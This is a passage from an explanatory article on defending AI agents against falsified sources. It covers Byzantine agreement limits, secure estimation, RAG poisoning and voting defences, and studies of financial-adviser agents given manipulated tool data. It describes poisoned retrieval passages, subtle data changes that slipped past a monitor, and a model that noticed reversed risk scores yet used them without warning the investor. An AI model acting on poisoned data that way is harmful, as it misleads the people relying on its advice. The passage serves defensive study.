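To do this, the falsifier must control several readings and know how they are related. In a power grid, those relationships depend on how the network is configured, which Liu and colleagues say is generally hard to find out. But in their simulation of a grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity. These results come from a simplified, linear model of power flow.

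Operators shouldn't rely on keeping the relation secret. A falsifier who can read the measurements may be able to work out H from them, and anyone can derive the count identity with elementary logic.

Protecting the readings is more reliable. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) reports that, with m meters and n unknown quantities, a falsifier who controls m − n + 1 meters can always escape detection. For the tank, control of any two readings is enough. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that operators can detect such attacks if and only if they protect a basic set of measurements, meaning enough of them to determine all the unknowns. Any three of the tank's readings form such a set. If three are protected, the falsifier can change only the fourth, and the readings then no longer balance.

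An operator who cares about only some of the quantities can protect fewer meters. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) looks for the smallest set of meters whose protection secures the chosen quantities. If only the tank's final level matters, protecting the final gauge is enough. A falsifier could still misstate the flows, but only in ways that fit the true final level.

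For an agent, a protected source is one that the falsifier cannot alter. The count identity sends all its queries to one service, so a dishonest service controls every reading. Dip and colleagues found that a consistent lie passes this check. A single count from a register that other people maintain could expose the lie.

### How many liars a vote can tolerate

A harness with enough sources may be able to recover the truth even when some of them are falsified. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that this is possible only if fewer than half of the sensors are falsified. Suppose two thermometers read 22°C and two read 31°C. Either pair could be the falsified one, so the harness can't tell from these readings alone which temperature is correct.

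A receiver can correct q false sensors only if any two possible states of the machine would give different readings on more than 2q sensors. Otherwise a falsifier can alter half of the sensors that differ, and the readings will fit both states.

This condition can lower the limit to well below half. Two states of the tank may differ in only two readings, as in the table above, so the operator can detect one false reading but can't correct it. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems reach the maximum if the receiver watches them for long enough, but a system with a simple structure, like the tank, can be an exception.

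Their ideal method looks for the smallest set of sensors that, if corrupted, would explain all the readings. This soon becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows. With 20 sensors, there are more than 430,000 possible sets of one to nine corrupted sensors, so they also give a faster calculation, which may correct fewer errors.

The proof assumes known linear equations, uncorrupted sensors without noise, and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. When sensors are noisy, a small falsification looks like ordinary random error. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) considers three noisy sensors, any one of which may be false, and shows how to find two that are still safe to use for the estimate.

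A stricter limit applies when several participants must agree. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, describes generals who communicate by messenger. Some are traitors, and the loyal ones must all adopt the same plan. To tolerate f traitors, there must be at least 3f + 1 generals.

If one of three generals is a traitor, the other two can't reliably agree on a plan. Suppose the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, and the other lieutenant says the commander told him to retreat. Either the commander or the second lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant can't tell which.

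With one commander and three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes the order he received to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions he then has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the others still has two correct versions. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

The two limits differ because Fawzi and colleagues assume a single receiver that sees every reading, so each sensor provides only one version of its reading. A traitorous general can send different messages to different generals, so the loyal ones must find out what the others heard, and some of those they ask may be lying.

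| Number of sources or participants | Most liars a single receiver can correct | Most liars among participants who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

Deliberate falsehoods are easier to handle when one agent reads several sources than when several agents query the sources separately and must then act together, for example to control one machine. A trusted harness reduces the harder problem to the easier one if it makes each query once and gives every agent the same result.

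Both limits are useful only if the operator can cap the number of dishonest sources, which is hard on the web, where one person can publish a hundred pages.

### Poisoned documents

Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program selects passages from a large collection of documents and the model answers from them. Anyone who can add documents to the collection can plant false passages for the search to find. *PoisonedRAG*, a 2024 study, introduced a standard way to create such passages, and researchers have since used it to test defences.

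*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposed RobustRAG, a system that divides the retrieved passages into groups that don't overlap, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A false passage can affect only the answer from its own group.

Having the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then taking a vote can guarantee the right answer despite some corrupted passages. Each corrupted passage can move one vote from the right answer to a wrong one, which reduces the lead by two. The right answer therefore survives k corrupted passages if it would have won by more than 2k votes without the corruption. If it would have won eight to two in a vote over ten passages, it survives two corrupted passages but might not survive three. Correct free-text answers can be worded differently, such as "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha",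 and RobustRAG has two methods for combining them.

The guarantee doesn't apply if the falsifier supplies most of the retrieved passages. It also gives no protection when the honest passages are wrong.

Separation can also make answers less accurate when nobody is lying. If one passage names the city where a company is based and another gives that city's population, neither alone is enough to work out how many people live in the company's home city. A correct answer that appears in only one passage may also be outvoted. Having the model read passages in larger groups reduces these problems but weakens the protection. Two false passages can affect at most two of ten answers if the model reads ten passages separately, but two of five if it reads them in pairs.

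*PRA-RAG* (2026) instead draws several samples of three passages from the eight that the search returns. It combines the samples' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. By default, its tests make 20% of the eight passages false, which rounds down to one, so a random sample avoids the false passage 62.5% of the time. With two false passages, a sample would avoid both only about 36% of the time, so the default setting is a fairly mild test.

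### Financial advice from manipulated data

Someone could profit by giving false data to a financial adviser. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents in that role respond. The study replayed 23-step conversations with ten investors on seven models, once with correct market data and once with manipulated data. The manipulated tool reversed each stock's 1-to-5 risk score, so Tesla's shares looked safe, and changed other figures and the news headlines to match.

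With manipulated data, agents recommended at least one stock that was too risky for the investor in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model. The rate was already 46% to 78% with correct data, partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from, so the manipulation explains only part of the 65% to 93%. On average, it pushed the riskiest recommendation a further 0.13 to 0.48 points above the investor's limit.

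A standard measure of recommendation quality barely changed, falling from 0.744 to 0.723 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it scores each stock the same way for every investor. An operator who watched only this measure would have missed the problem. No model explicitly questioned the tool's reliability in any of the 1,563 turns with manipulated data. Sonnet 4.6 noticed the reversed scores in about 5 of its 230 turns but used them anyway.

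A monitor that compared the scores with correct ones caught every full reversal. Wu and colleagues then changed the scores by at most one point, which the monitor allowed, or changed only the headlines, which it didn't check. They measured how far Sonnet 4.6's recommendations moved on a scale where 0 means no change. The shift was 0.233 with the small score changes, 0.176 with the headline changes, and 0.384 with the full manipulation.

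However, two runs with correct data differed by 0.174 to 0.230 on the commercial models. The effect of the headlines is therefore no larger than this ordinary variation, and the effect of the small score changes is barely larger. The experiment clearly shows that such changes can escape the monitor, but it is weak evidence that they do much harm.

*Sell Me This Stock*, a later, eight-model version of the study, also tested defences. Asking the agent to verify its own answer failed because the agent read the same manipulated data again. Comparing the data with what the model already knew about the stocks flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns on one leading model, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall. As with the warnings that Dip and colleagues tested, the agent could still use the flagged value. The study recommends checking suitability against a data source that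 the agent can't influence. That source must also be out of the falsifier's reach, and the harness should block any recommendation that fails the check.

Cautious wording in the answer is no substitute for telling the investor that the data are false. Sonnet 4.6 added cautionary language to unsafe recommendations in 69% of turns, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so in 14%. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which tests search agents on manipulated web pages, sensibly counts a recommendation as an endorsement even if the agent adds "do your own research".

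### Signatures, provenance and test questions

A digital signature lets the harness check that a message came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since. Signatures also help the three generals, because the second lieutenant can't claim that the commander ordered a retreat unless he has a signed order. If he has one, the commander signed two contradictory orders and must be the traitor. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signed messages, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

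But a signature shows only who signed a message, not whether the message is true. The sample catalogue could sign its wrong count, and a thermometer that someone has warmed by hand would sign a false temperature. In a power grid, signed readings reveal changes made between the meter and the control centre, but they don't help if the falsifier controls the meter. An old message also keeps its valid signature, so a falsifier could present last month's price as current unless the signed text includes the time and the request it answers.

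Provenance is a record of where a value came from and what has happened to it since. It helps an agent spot copied pages and trace the effects of a bad value, but it can't show that the original value was right. A falsifier can also invent the record, so each party that handles the data should sign its own entry. Missing provenance isn't evidence of falsehood, since most honest web pages have none.

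Test questions with known answers check whether a source tells the truth only on the questions asked. They work best against random errors. A deliberate falsifier is more likely to lie about one subject, and if that subject comes up in one test question in 200, a set of 20 tests has only about a 10% chance of including it. The harness should therefore write test questions about the subjects that matter most, make them look like ordinary requests, and keep changing them, because a source that recognises a test can answer it honestly and lie the rest of the time.

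The operator can avoid the problem of recognisable tests by choosing which answers to check after the source has given them. If the operator compares a random 5% of the catalogue's answers with the original laboratory records, nobody can predict which answers will be checked, and after 14 false answers the operator will more likely than not have caught at least one. A single false answer still has a 95% chance of going unchecked, so a person or an independent source should check every value that could lead to serious or irreversible harm before the agent acts on it.
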